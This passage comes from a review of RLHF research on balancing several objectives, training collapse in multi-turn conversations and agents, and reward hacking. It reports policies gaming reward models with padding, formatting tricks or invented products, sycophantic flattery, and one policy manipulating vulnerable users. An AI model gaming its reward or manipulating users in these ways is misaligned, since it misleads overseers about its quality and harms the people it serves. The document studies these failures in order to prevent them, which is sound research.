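Developers can also set a limit on harm and let training find the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. A positive cost means that a reply is harmful, and a negative cost means that it is harmless. The objective is:

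maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. To enforce the limit, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus λ times (average cost + d). The multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it. The policy still maximises a weighted sum at any moment, but the weight on safety depends on how harmful its replies currently are.

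After three rounds of training, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. These figures do not isolate the effect of the multiplier, because every round added new preference data and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harm. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is more informative. Very high and very low weights improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated their results below the adjustable multiplier's.

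Asking separate questions also made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to meet the safety limit, but settled for a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible reply will meet it. An average can hide serious harm. If 90% of replies have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes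 another successor, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

Limits can also stop a policy from raising a reward past the point where it is useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other measures of text quality as a proxy for true quality.

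When the team trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They estimated quality for different combinations of the two rewards and found that the best combination did not match the two separate peaks. The safe limit for one reward therefore depends on the level of the other. In counselling, for instance, a high comfort score might reflect kindness when truthfulness is also high, but flattery when it is low.

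Their best method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at its target. Its multipliers could become negative, which pushed down a reward that had risen too high. It produced better text than PPO with fixed weights and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. But targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and the team needed measurements of true quality to find good ones. A version that maximised both rewards but kept them below their limits did worse, and the team thinks this was because training was unstable. The experiment was also small, with two rewards and one line of dialogue at a time.

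### Someone still has to choose

None of these methods determines how much comfort a developer should give up for a given amount of safety. Safe RLHF needs a safety margin, and conditional rewards need a threshold and an order of importance. Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights make the choice less visible. They put more weight on whichever reward has the lowest average, which assumes that a score of 0.7 means the same for every goal. A critic could say that these methods only move the value judgement somewhere else.

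The value judgement is unavoidable, but some ways of making it have more predictable results. Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on an ordinary length reward did not consistently make answers longer. When they gave the reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of answers that were too long, as a developer would expect. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics task, doubling the weight of accuracy relative to format and length raised accuracy from 37.5% to 45.9% when the weights stayed fixed, while accuracy reached 57.4% with adaptive weights that started from the same ratio. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that setting weights is difficult for large companies too.

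Leaving the choice to the raters does not avoid the problem, because the reward model then combines their aims in a way that nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens when raters judge by different standards and the reward model has no information about which standard each rater used. It proves that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the reward model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, which is a reply's average chance of being preferred to another reply. The voting rule of the same name works in the same way.

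Their example is a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and would each gain 10 units of benefit from the information, while the other 80% would find it a slight nuisance and lose 1 unit. The average benefit is 1.2 units, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of raters prefer a reply without it, so the reward model learns to leave it out. The comparisons record which reply each rater prefers, but not how strongly.

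The same thing happens when raters have different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They recorded how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it picked the reply that people had found more helpful on harmless prompts:

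| Training data and scoring rule | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the team trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each reply, then judged the reply by a score near the bottom of that range. A reply that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, because the two groups of raters would disagree about it, so this cautious method gives it a lower score. The method nearly halved failures with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness, even though the model had no information about which instructions each rater had followed. Choosing to be cautious is still a value judgement, but the developer makes it openly. The team tested only reward models and did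 not train a policy on the cautious scores.

### Why a conversation makes fixed weights worse

None of these experiments trained a policy on whole conversations, and Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. The claim that conversation makes fixed weights worse therefore rests mainly on reasoning.

One reason is that some goals earn reward at every turn, while others matter only occasionally. With weights of 0.5 for comfort, 0.3 for truthfulness and 0.2 for safety, asking the counselling user about her doctor scored 0.65 at turn three, and congratulating her scored 0.62. Suppose the question also leaves her uneasy, so that comfort is 0.4 lower at each of turns four and five than it would have been after a congratulation. This lowers the total score by 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, far more than the 0.03 gained at turn three, so congratulating her scores higher over the whole conversation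 even though the weights have not changed.

The developer could raise the weight on safety, making the weights 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Asking about the doctor then scores higher again, by 0.09. But at turn one, the user might only have mentioned a bad day at work. Suppose that telling her to see a therapist scores 0.4 lower for comfort than consoling her, but 0.2 higher for safety. With the new weights, the advice to see a therapist scores higher overall, by 0.06. If the model gives this advice to every unhappy user, it has the habit that Bai and colleagues saw in their early policies.

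A conversation may also make it easier for one goal to crowd out another. Almost any reply can comfort the user a little more, but she decides to call her doctor at most once, perhaps after several good replies in a row. This resembles the difference between tidy formatting and correct answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. If few simulated conversations end with that decision, the policy will learn to comfort her long before it has enough successful examples to learn to persuade her.

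If the weights could change from turn to turn, safety could count for more once the user mentions her medication. But the assistant influences what the user talks about. If it is harder to score well on replies about medication than on replies about her weekend, the policy can get more reward by changing the subject.

Limits on harm have a similar weakness if they apply to the average over a conversation, because nine harmless replies can offset one dangerous one. A limit on every turn would prevent this, but only if the cost model rates a warm congratulation at turn three as harmful when it could lead to withdrawal symptoms and a relapse.

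## The case that instability comes from noisy credit and the training algorithm

Some researchers think training becomes unstable because it is hard to tell which replies in a long conversation earned the score. In their view, the score for a conversation with ten replies is such weak evidence about any one of them that updates depend more on chance than on quality, and with standard algorithms this noise can make training collapse. This could happen even if the objectives were weighted correctly, every turn had a limit, and the reward were perfect.

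### Why a longer conversation gives a weaker signal

Suppose the counselling assistant's reply at turn three adds 0.1 to the total score of the conversation. Each turn also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, because the simulated user happens to be more or less forthcoming. If the noise at different turns is independent, the variances add up:

variance of the total = number of turns × 0.2²

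This gives a variance of 0.16 for four turns and 0.80 for 20. A developer could measure the reply's effect by comparing n conversations that contain it with n that contain an alternative. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × variance / n). Reducing it to 0.05, half the effect, takes 128 conversations of each kind at four turns and 640 at 20, five times as many. Averaging the turns' scores instead of adding them doesn't change how many conversations are needed, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

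The independence assumption is doubtful, because a user who is upset at turn four will probably still be upset at turn five. If the noise were identical at every turn, the variance would be 25 times as large at 20 turns as at four. The variance would grow more slowly if users tended to recover after a bad turn. A single final score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, however long the conversation is, but one reply in 20 turns will usually change that score less than one reply in four turns.

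Some algorithms, such as REFUEL, remove part of the noise by comparing two conversations that are identical up to the chosen turn. For a reply at turn 17 of 20, only the last four turns then add noise. The conversations in a GRPO group usually share only their opening, so every turn adds noise.

Noise alone should only slow learning, and more samples would compensate for it. It doesn't explain why a model would lose the ability to do a task it has learned.

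### The echo trap

Most of the evidence on collapse comes from agents, which are language models that act step by step in a game, on a website or with a search engine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen models on four tasks: Bandit (a gambling choice), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Frozen Lake (a walk across slippery ice) and WebShop (shopping on a mock website). For each update, the model made 16 attempts from each of eight starting points, with at most five turns per attempt. The team tried both GRPO and PPO.

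On Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved, then collapsed under both algorithms. Early in the Bandit runs, the model reasoned about its options in varied ways, but later it repeated fixed phrases. The researchers call this the *echo trap*. Training reinforces a pattern of reasoning that happened to earn a reward, so the model uses it more often and has fewer alternatives to learn from in its next attempts.

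The loss of variety often came before performance fell. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts from the same starting point dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each change to the model's parameters, spiked at about the same time. Similar spikes came at step 170 on Bandit and step 110 on Sokoban, and training was unlikely to recover after them.

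*RAGEN* then trained only on the starting points where rewards varied most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of starting points extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. This filtering helped GRPO less.

These results only partly support the idea that long interactions cause the problem. Training collapsed on Bandit, which has a single turn, and both algorithms did well on the multi-turn WebShop. The team attributes the success on WebShop to the model's high initial rewards there. GRPO gives every token the same advantage, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because PPO collapsed too.

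### When every attempt scores alike

If every conversation in a GRPO group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero. The model may still change, because the training objective often includes a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) proved in *RAGEN-2* that the reward's contribution to the gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. They also sorted training prompts into six groups by reward variance, and found that the reward's contribution grew with the variance while the other terms' contribution stayed flat. When attempts score nearly alike, updates therefore come mostly from terms unrelated to solving the problem.

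The result can be what the researchers call *template collapse*, in which the model's reasoning varies in wording but hardly depends on the problem. Engineers often monitor variety using entropy, which can stay high during template collapse because it only compares answers to the same prompt. Wang, Gui and colleagues instead checked how well each piece of reasoning could be matched to the prompt that produced it. Across runs, a measure of this kind correlated with success at +0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. A counselling assistant with this problem might respond to a user who mentions their medication by saying that things will improve, wording it differently each time.

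To test the cause, the team ranked Sokoban prompts by how much their rewards varied and trained four models, each on a different quarter. Success was 21.1% with the quarter that varied most, 19.5% with the next, and about 11% with each of the other two. Dropping prompts whose rewards varied little raised PPO's average peak success on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. With GRPO, the average rose by 3.7 points, but success on Frozen Lake fell by three points.

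High variance is useful only if attempts differ because of what the model did. When Frozen Lake was 80–100% random, filtering no longer helped much, because attempts differed mainly by luck. An erratic simulated user could cause the same problem in a conversation.

GRPO can also exaggerate tiny differences, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Two conversations that score 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. GDPO has the same weakness within each reward. *EIBench* describes a remedy, never dividing by less than 0.1, which shrinks the two advantages to −0.05 and +0.05. In its experiments on emotional conversations, removing this floor lowered the trained model's score from 22.4 to 14.4.

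### Critics and stale samples

A critic can give each turn separate credit, but only if it can predict how the rest of the conversation will go. In the RAGEN experiments, PPO collapsed later than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban but was less stable on Frozen Lake, probably because the agent's random slips there make the outcome hard to predict. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes a version of PPO that estimates an advantage for each turn and clips a whole reply if its probability has changed too much. This version was generally steadier than ordinary PPO on agent tasks, including some on which GRPO training collapsed.

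Clipping matters more when training uses stale samples. Long interactions take time to generate, so many systems keep updating the policy while an older version finishes them. The algorithm corrects for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and standard clipping applies to each ratio separately. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token reply becomes 1% more probable. Each ratio is well within a 20% limit, but the whole reply becomes about 21,000 times as probable.

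The situations in the samples also go out of date. *RTPO* (2026) points out that once the policy has drifted, the later turns of an old sample may start from situations that the current policy would no longer reach. Clipping individual tokens can't correct this. Another mismatch arises when the software shortens or summarises the history to generate replies but computes updates from the full history.

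*ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several algorithms on a household text game, WebShop, Sokoban and mathematics with software tools. Algorithms with loose clipping collapsed, while those that clipped based on the average change across a whole reply improved steadily. The paper's own method combines this kind of clipping with finer-grained advantages and removes groups with identical rewards. It improved on GRPO by 25.2% on average.

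Preparation before the comparison also made a large difference. On the household game, first training the model to imitate successful attempts raised GRPO's success rate by about 21 points, and adding a KL penalty raised it by another 18. A collapse may therefore be due as much to a poor starting point as to the algorithm.

Two studies of other agents describe similar failures. In *T²PO* (2026), success fell while KL divergence and gradient size exploded. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) traces irreversible collapses to a sharp fall in probability ratios, and reports that its correction scored 10.6 points higher than Search-R1, an earlier search agent. Neither study involved conversations with users.

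### When the model's own mistakes become its input

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, studied what happens when a policy learns from recorded dialogues but then has to continue its own. If εₜ measures how far its replies differ from the recorded assistant's at turn t, and no turn can earn or lose more than R, the difference in total reward over H turns is at most:

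R × (H · ε₀ + (H − 1) · ε₁ + … + 1 · ε_(H−1))

Early differences count more because they change everything that follows. If ε is the same at every turn, the sum is 10ε for four turns and 210ε for 20, so the bound grows 21-fold. The largest possible total reward grows fivefold, so the bound becomes about four times as large relative to that total. The bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict that training will collapse.

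The paper gives the example of a model acting as a maths tutor that makes a small mistake in its first turn. A real student would object or become confused, but a model trained only on flawless lessons has never had to recover from its own error, so it may make another. This may be why the REFUEL variant trained on recorded histories did so badly in one experiment.

Training on the policy's own conversations gives it practice at recovering from bad turns, but also puts those turns into the training data. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes "void turns", in which the model produces nothing usable, as a major cause of collapse. Discarding every attempt that contained one made training more stable. The survey also states that PPO and GRPO are stable with single turns but often become unstable with several. This may be right as a general tendency, but single-turn training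 can also collapse, as it did in the Bandit runs.

### Giving each turn its own credit

Most researchers who tested turn-level credit in actual dialogues measured how well the model performed, not how often training collapsed. Their results are good evidence that shared credit wastes information, but weaker evidence that it causes instability.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, introduced ITPO, which learns turn-level rewards from final scores alone. A second language model, trained alongside the policy, assigns each token a reward:

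token reward = β · log(probability under the second model / probability under the reference model)

Training adjusts the second model so that the token rewards, summed over a conversation, predict the final score. ITPO then adds up the token rewards within each turn to get a turn reward, and this cancels much of their noise. A normalised version uses the turn rewards only to divide the final score among the turns, in shares proportional to e^(turn reward / η). For example, with η = 1 and a final score of 0.8, three turns with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 receive about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07.

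The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters in conversations with a simulated user. They compared normalised ITPO with giving every turn the same credit or, for PPO, leaving the critic to divide it. Besides PPO and GRPO, they used a leave-one-out method, whose baseline is the average score of the other conversations in the group:

| Training | Maths tutoring: accuracy | Writing: overlap with the target text | Medical advice: diagnosis score |
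|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Leave-one-out with ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| GRPO with ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| PPO with ITPO | 27.2 | 45.2 | 62.4 |

ITPO improved all nine results, although the gain for PPO in maths was tiny. Dividing the score among turns at random did about as well as sharing it equally, so the benefit comes from identifying which turns deserve credit. The critic did worst on medical advice but slightly better than the other two methods on writing, so critics don't always fail in conversations.

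Three experts also picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Normalised ITPO matched 48 of these 64 choices, compared with 58 for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and an expected 16 for random guesses. The learned credit is therefore much better than chance, but it still misses a quarter of the experts' choices.

*EIBench* instead bases turn-level credit on changes in the simulated user's state, recorded as two numbers between 0 and 100: how upset the user is, and how willing she is to trust and engage with the assistant. A reply that makes her 10 points less upset and raises her trust by 10 earns 0.1. The training method adjusts each turn's advantage as follows:

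advantage of a turn = advantage of the conversation + 15 × (turn's reward − average turn reward in that conversation)

Suppose a conversation has an advantage of 0.5 and its three turns earn 0.10, −0.02 and 0.04. The average is 0.04, so the turns' advantages are 1.4, −0.4 and 0.5. Training makes the second reply less likely even though the conversation did well. Subtracting the average makes the adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the conversation's average advantage.

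In conversations of up to eight turns, this training raised the score of Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4. A score of 0 means the user ends where she started, and +100 means every conversation reaches its target. Training without turn-level credit brought the model only to −4.9, and it stopped improving after about 80 steps. Training without subtracting the average brought it to +10.0. The fully trained model still scored +16.6 when a different model played the user, so its improvement was not specific to one simulator.

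The stalled run is the clearest sign in these dialogue experiments that shared credit can hold back training. But the remedy rewards whatever immediately improves the user's mood, which could include the congratulation at turn three. The benchmark also includes scenes where the assistant has to keep a boundary under pressure. The trained model scored +0.2 in those scenes, up from −21.4, so it had learned to do more than give in, although the user still ended the conversation feeling hardly better than at the start.

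### Sharp peaks in the reward

Spikes in the gradient, which the RAGEN team treats as a sign of collapse, can also accompany reward hacking. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that many exploits are sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change to the reply changes the score a great deal. True quality usually changes more gradually, so a very sharp peak is probably an error. Their method therefore penalises large gradients:

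maximise average reward − γ · (size of the gradient)²

To do this with little extra computation, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients indicates how to change the model so that the gradient shrinks. In one set-up, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the replies.

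In ordinary single-reply RLHF, a judge compared the trained models' replies with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. The two smaller models also did best with the gradient penalty, by smaller margins.

The difference was larger when a weak language model graded school maths answers. Without a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. A smaller model learned to exploit the grader by adding unnecessary brackets and formatting tags, and its gradient grew as the hacking began.

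An engineer who sees the gradient grow therefore can't tell from this alone whether the policy is hacking its reward or breaking down for some other reason. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty may favour errors that form a broad plateau instead of a peak. Sycophancy could be such an error, because a reward model that overrates agreement may do so however the assistant phrases it. The researchers tested only single replies, so the effect on long conversations is unknown.

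### Telling hacking from collapse

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) proposes classifying failures by how the reward and the scores from outside judges change between two checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. A change counts as hacking if the reward rises while the main judge's score falls, and as collapse if both fall. If two judges' scores move in opposite directions, the study records a disagreement, which can overlap with hacking or collapse.

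The study used policies about the size of GPT-2, trained with PPO and other methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Claude and GPT-4o mini rated replies for helpfulness from 1 to 10. There were 61 sets of checkpoint results, which gave 31 changes in average scores and 1,920 changes in the reply to a particular prompt:

| Type of change | Average scores (31) | Individual prompts (1,920) |
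|---|---|---|
| Reward up, judge down (hacking) | 4 | 127 |
| Both down (collapse) | 5 | 99 |
| Both up | 7 | 100 |
| Reward down, judge up | 6 | 122 |
| No change in either | 0 | 748 |
| Mixed | 9 | 724 |
| Judges disagree (overlaps with the rows above) | 14 | 75 |

Hacking was most common when PPO ran without a KL penalty, occurring on 14.5% of prompts. In three of 12 training set-ups, some individual prompts showed hacking that the average scores did not. In one example, advice about tax software came to include invented products called "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The reward rose while both judges' scores fell sharply.

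These counts are weak evidence of how common each failure is. In 448 of the prompt-level changes, both the reward and the main judge's score changed. If each had gone up or down at random, each of the four combinations would have had about 112 cases, which isn't far from the actual counts of 99 to 127. Each judge also rated each reply only once, so some of the apparent hacking is probably noise. "Collapse" here means only that both scores fell between two checkpoints, which is much milder than the breakdowns in the agent studies.

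### Are the two failures independent?

Training can collapse even when the reward is sound. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes abrupt collapses in search agents trained with GRPO on rewards that a program can check, and notes that PPO tends to be more stable in comparable settings. Training also collapsed in Sokoban and Frozen Lake, where the rules of the game determine whether an attempt succeeds. No learned reward model was involved, so better preference data would not have prevented those collapses.

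But reward hacking can also lead to instability. When Baldo and colleagues' model put "galactic" into almost every story, its stories became more alike. If all the replies in a group use the same trick and get the same score, GRPO has no score differences to learn from, and the policy stalls or drifts towards a template. An engineer might then blame the algorithm, although the instability began with an error in the reward.

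Noisy credit can also delay reward hacking, because it is hard for a policy to learn a manipulation that takes several turns when the training signal doesn't identify which reply earned the reward. That may be why Williams and colleagues saw unstable training but no significant increase in harmful behaviour when they extended the horizon to ten steps. If so, better credit assignment would make it easier to train on long conversations, but it would also make a faulty reward easier to exploit.

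## Whether the reward can be repaired faster than it is exploited

Developers who catch a policy exploiting the reward can correct the reward and train again. Some researchers expect better reward models to end the problem, because each correction leaves fewer errors to exploit. Others expect the policy to keep finding new flaws, because a reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons while the policy can try a practically unlimited number of replies. If the first group is right, developers should focus on preference data and reward-model design before training starts. If the second is right, they will need to look for new exploits throughout training.

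### Combining several reward models

An early repair was to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they would make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in a version of Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

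They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models score a bad reply at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 3.0, and all score a good reply at 0.8. The bad reply has the higher average, 1.0 to 0.8. The good reply scores higher under the other two, more cautious rules, because it still gets 0.8, while the bad reply gets 0.4 for its lowest score and about 0.5 when half the variance is subtracted from its average.

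With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 replies, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and 75% when they were noisy. Under the cautious rules, quality never fell after its peak. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which lowered the final score considerably.

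Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. They concluded in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preference data, which produced 25 reward models for each task and model size.

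On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries or dialogue replies, they disagreed more than half the time. Standard accuracy tests therefore can't show a developer which reward model will stay reliable during training. Ensembles with separately pretrained members did better than the kind Coste and colleagues used, whose members differ only in fine-tuning and take less compute to train. Even so, the policies learned exploits that every member rewarded. Summarisers wrote too little when trained for factual accuracy and too much when trained for summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

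*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this pattern by proving that larger ensembles remove independent errors but converge on any bias their members share. If each of 25 reward models overrates agreement by 0.3 and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging them cuts the noise to 0.1 but leaves the bias at 0.3. This may partly explain why the two studies differ. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the errors did not systematically benefit any kind of reply, whereas human raters may share a taste for long or flattering ones.

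### Removing what should not count

Another approach is to remove a known bias from the reward. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for length, since policies often learn to write longer replies that are no better. It gives the reward model two outputs, whose sum has to predict people's choices. Training pushes one output to follow the reply's length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other.

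ODIN almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. Among policies that wrote replies of similar length, those trained with ODIN generally did better than those trained with an explicit length penalty. Adjusting the reinforcement learning instead was less reliable. A stronger KL penalty stopped replies from growing but also kept their quality close to where it started, and capping the reward helped only if the cap was well chosen.

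ODIN works against length bias because a program can count words. Measuring whether a counselling assistant soothes a user who needs a warning would be much harder. A developer also has to know that a bias exists before removing it.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to remove irrelevant features without naming them. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each reply into a short numerical code and computes the score from the code alone. It learns the code by this rule:

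maximise I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

X stands for the replies, Y for raters' choice between them and S for the replies' codes. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term keeps whatever helps predict the choice, and the second discards other details of the replies. If raters don't care whether a reply opens with "Okay", the code can leave that out.

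GPT-4 compared Llama-2 policies trained with different reward models. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM beat a standard reward model in 58.5% of comparisons and lost 13.9%, with the rest tied. It also beat the average of an ensemble, by 49.2% to 15.3%. With InfoRM, quality no longer fell late in training on helpfulness prompts, but it still fell somewhat on harmlessness prompts. On the harmlessness prompts, a standard reward model with a KL penalty was a strong competitor to InfoRM, and when the policy was a Qwen model, the standard model with the penalty won by 37.8% to 29.7%.

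Miao and colleagues also noticed that replies which exploited the reward had codes far from those of ordinary replies. Penalising this distance reversed the Qwen result, putting InfoRM ahead by 33.9% to 27.1%. Engineers can also track the share of unusual codes and stop training when it jumps.

These results are encouraging, but they cover only familiar exploits, because the researchers identified hacked replies by giving GPT-4 a list of known behaviours, such as excessive caution and repetition. The method also keeps whatever predicts people's choices, so it can't correct for raters who prefer flattery.

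### Writing penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues doubt that any fixed reward model can stay free of exploits. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds penalties while the policy trains:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties the reply triggers

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the replies that scored above average for their prompt, because training is about to reinforce those replies. If it finds the same habit in replies to at least two prompts, it can write one new penalty with a title and a description. A second check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones. A smaller model tests every new reply against the whole list, and the system drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

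Suppose a long reply with three questions scores 1.2 and triggers two penalties, while a plain reply scores 0.6 and triggers none. The long reply's reward falls to 0.2, so training now favours the plain one.

The team trained Qwen policies for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing, and tested them on outside benchmarks. MindEval, the counselling benchmark, runs from 1 to 6, and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100:

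| Training | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The first row shows the run in which most replies came to begin with "Okay". With penalties, the reward model's score ended lower in both tasks, but the benchmark scores ended higher. The language model that wrote the penalties also played the patient and judged the counselling conversations, which could have biased the result. But when two other models judged the same conversations, the gap at step 200 was wider, at 0.52 and 0.70 points instead of 0.43.

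Most of the improvement was in style. Late in training, the penalties raised the score for natural, unformulaic communication from 2.52 to 3.66, but raised the score for clinical accuracy only from 3.54 to 3.73. In one conversation, a user said that irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone began with "Okay", recapped the user's week at length and offered a bulleted list of exercises. The policy trained with penalties briefly asked what had happened as the irritation built up.

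Some habits spread to the reasoning the policy wrote before answering, although the reward model doesn't score that reasoning. In creative writing without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the prompts' source, an internet forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

Penalties were sometimes slow to arrive. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread even in the penalised run until a penalty covered them explicitly. The language model added 11 counselling penalties in the first 100 steps and nine in the next 100, so it was still identifying problems at nearly the same rate. However, five of the 20 penalties describe versions of the same habit, explaining symptoms or techniques at unnecessary length, so the policy may have been producing variants of old exploits more than new ones.

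Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method acts only on behaviour already visible in the replies. It can't prevent an exploit from starting, and it could easily miss a rare one. Williams and colleagues' policy, for example, learned to manipulate the 2% of users who were vulnerable. If 2% of prompts came from such users, a sample of 16 prompts would include two or more of these only about 4% of the time. This would probably happen at least once over the 40 samples in a 200-step run, but perhaps long after the policy had learned the manipulation. Even then, the language model would have to recognise it.

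### Retraining the reward model on its own exploits

Baldo and colleagues used the errors that the penalties had revealed in their reward model to test directly whether correcting them ends the hacking. They collected replies from training and built about 15,000 new pairs, each containing two replies to the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter, and the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples, retrained the reward model and trained a policy on it.

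The benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward score kept climbing. The team ran Dynalize with the new reward model and found 15 penalties, which they describe as "mostly different" from the earlier ones. The new reward model was hardly more accurate on test data, at 78.61% compared with 78.48%. Better accuracy would not have guaranteed safety, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that equally accurate reward models can conflict.

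One of the new exploits, excessive brevity, was the opposite of an old one. The original reward model gave padded replies higher scores, and the corrective pairs trained the new one to score them lower. The new penalties include one for ending a conversation with a curt fragment such as "Night." The correction may have gone too far and caused the new model to reward replies that were too short.

This is the best evidence that policies find new flaws after a repair, but it is weaker than it looks. At least six of the 15 new penalties closely resemble earlier ones, including those for asking several questions at once, offering a menu of answers and restating the user's words before a question. For these habits, the retraining seems not to have removed the old flaw, so the policy could still exploit it. The test also lacks a second run with the original reward model. Two such runs might produce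 different exploits by chance, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the repair.

The corrective pairs may not have been the best repair either. The old reward model helped select the preferred replies, so any errors that the penalties didn't cover could pass into the new data. A language model also decided which replies were bad, whereas clinical psychologists had supplied the original preferences. Supporters of better reward models could reasonably say that one round of automatically generated corrections is not a fair test of their view.

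Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that increasing the data from 30,000 to 45,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 2%. With returns this small, collecting enough data to end reward hacking would be very expensive.

### Whether rubrics are harder to exploit

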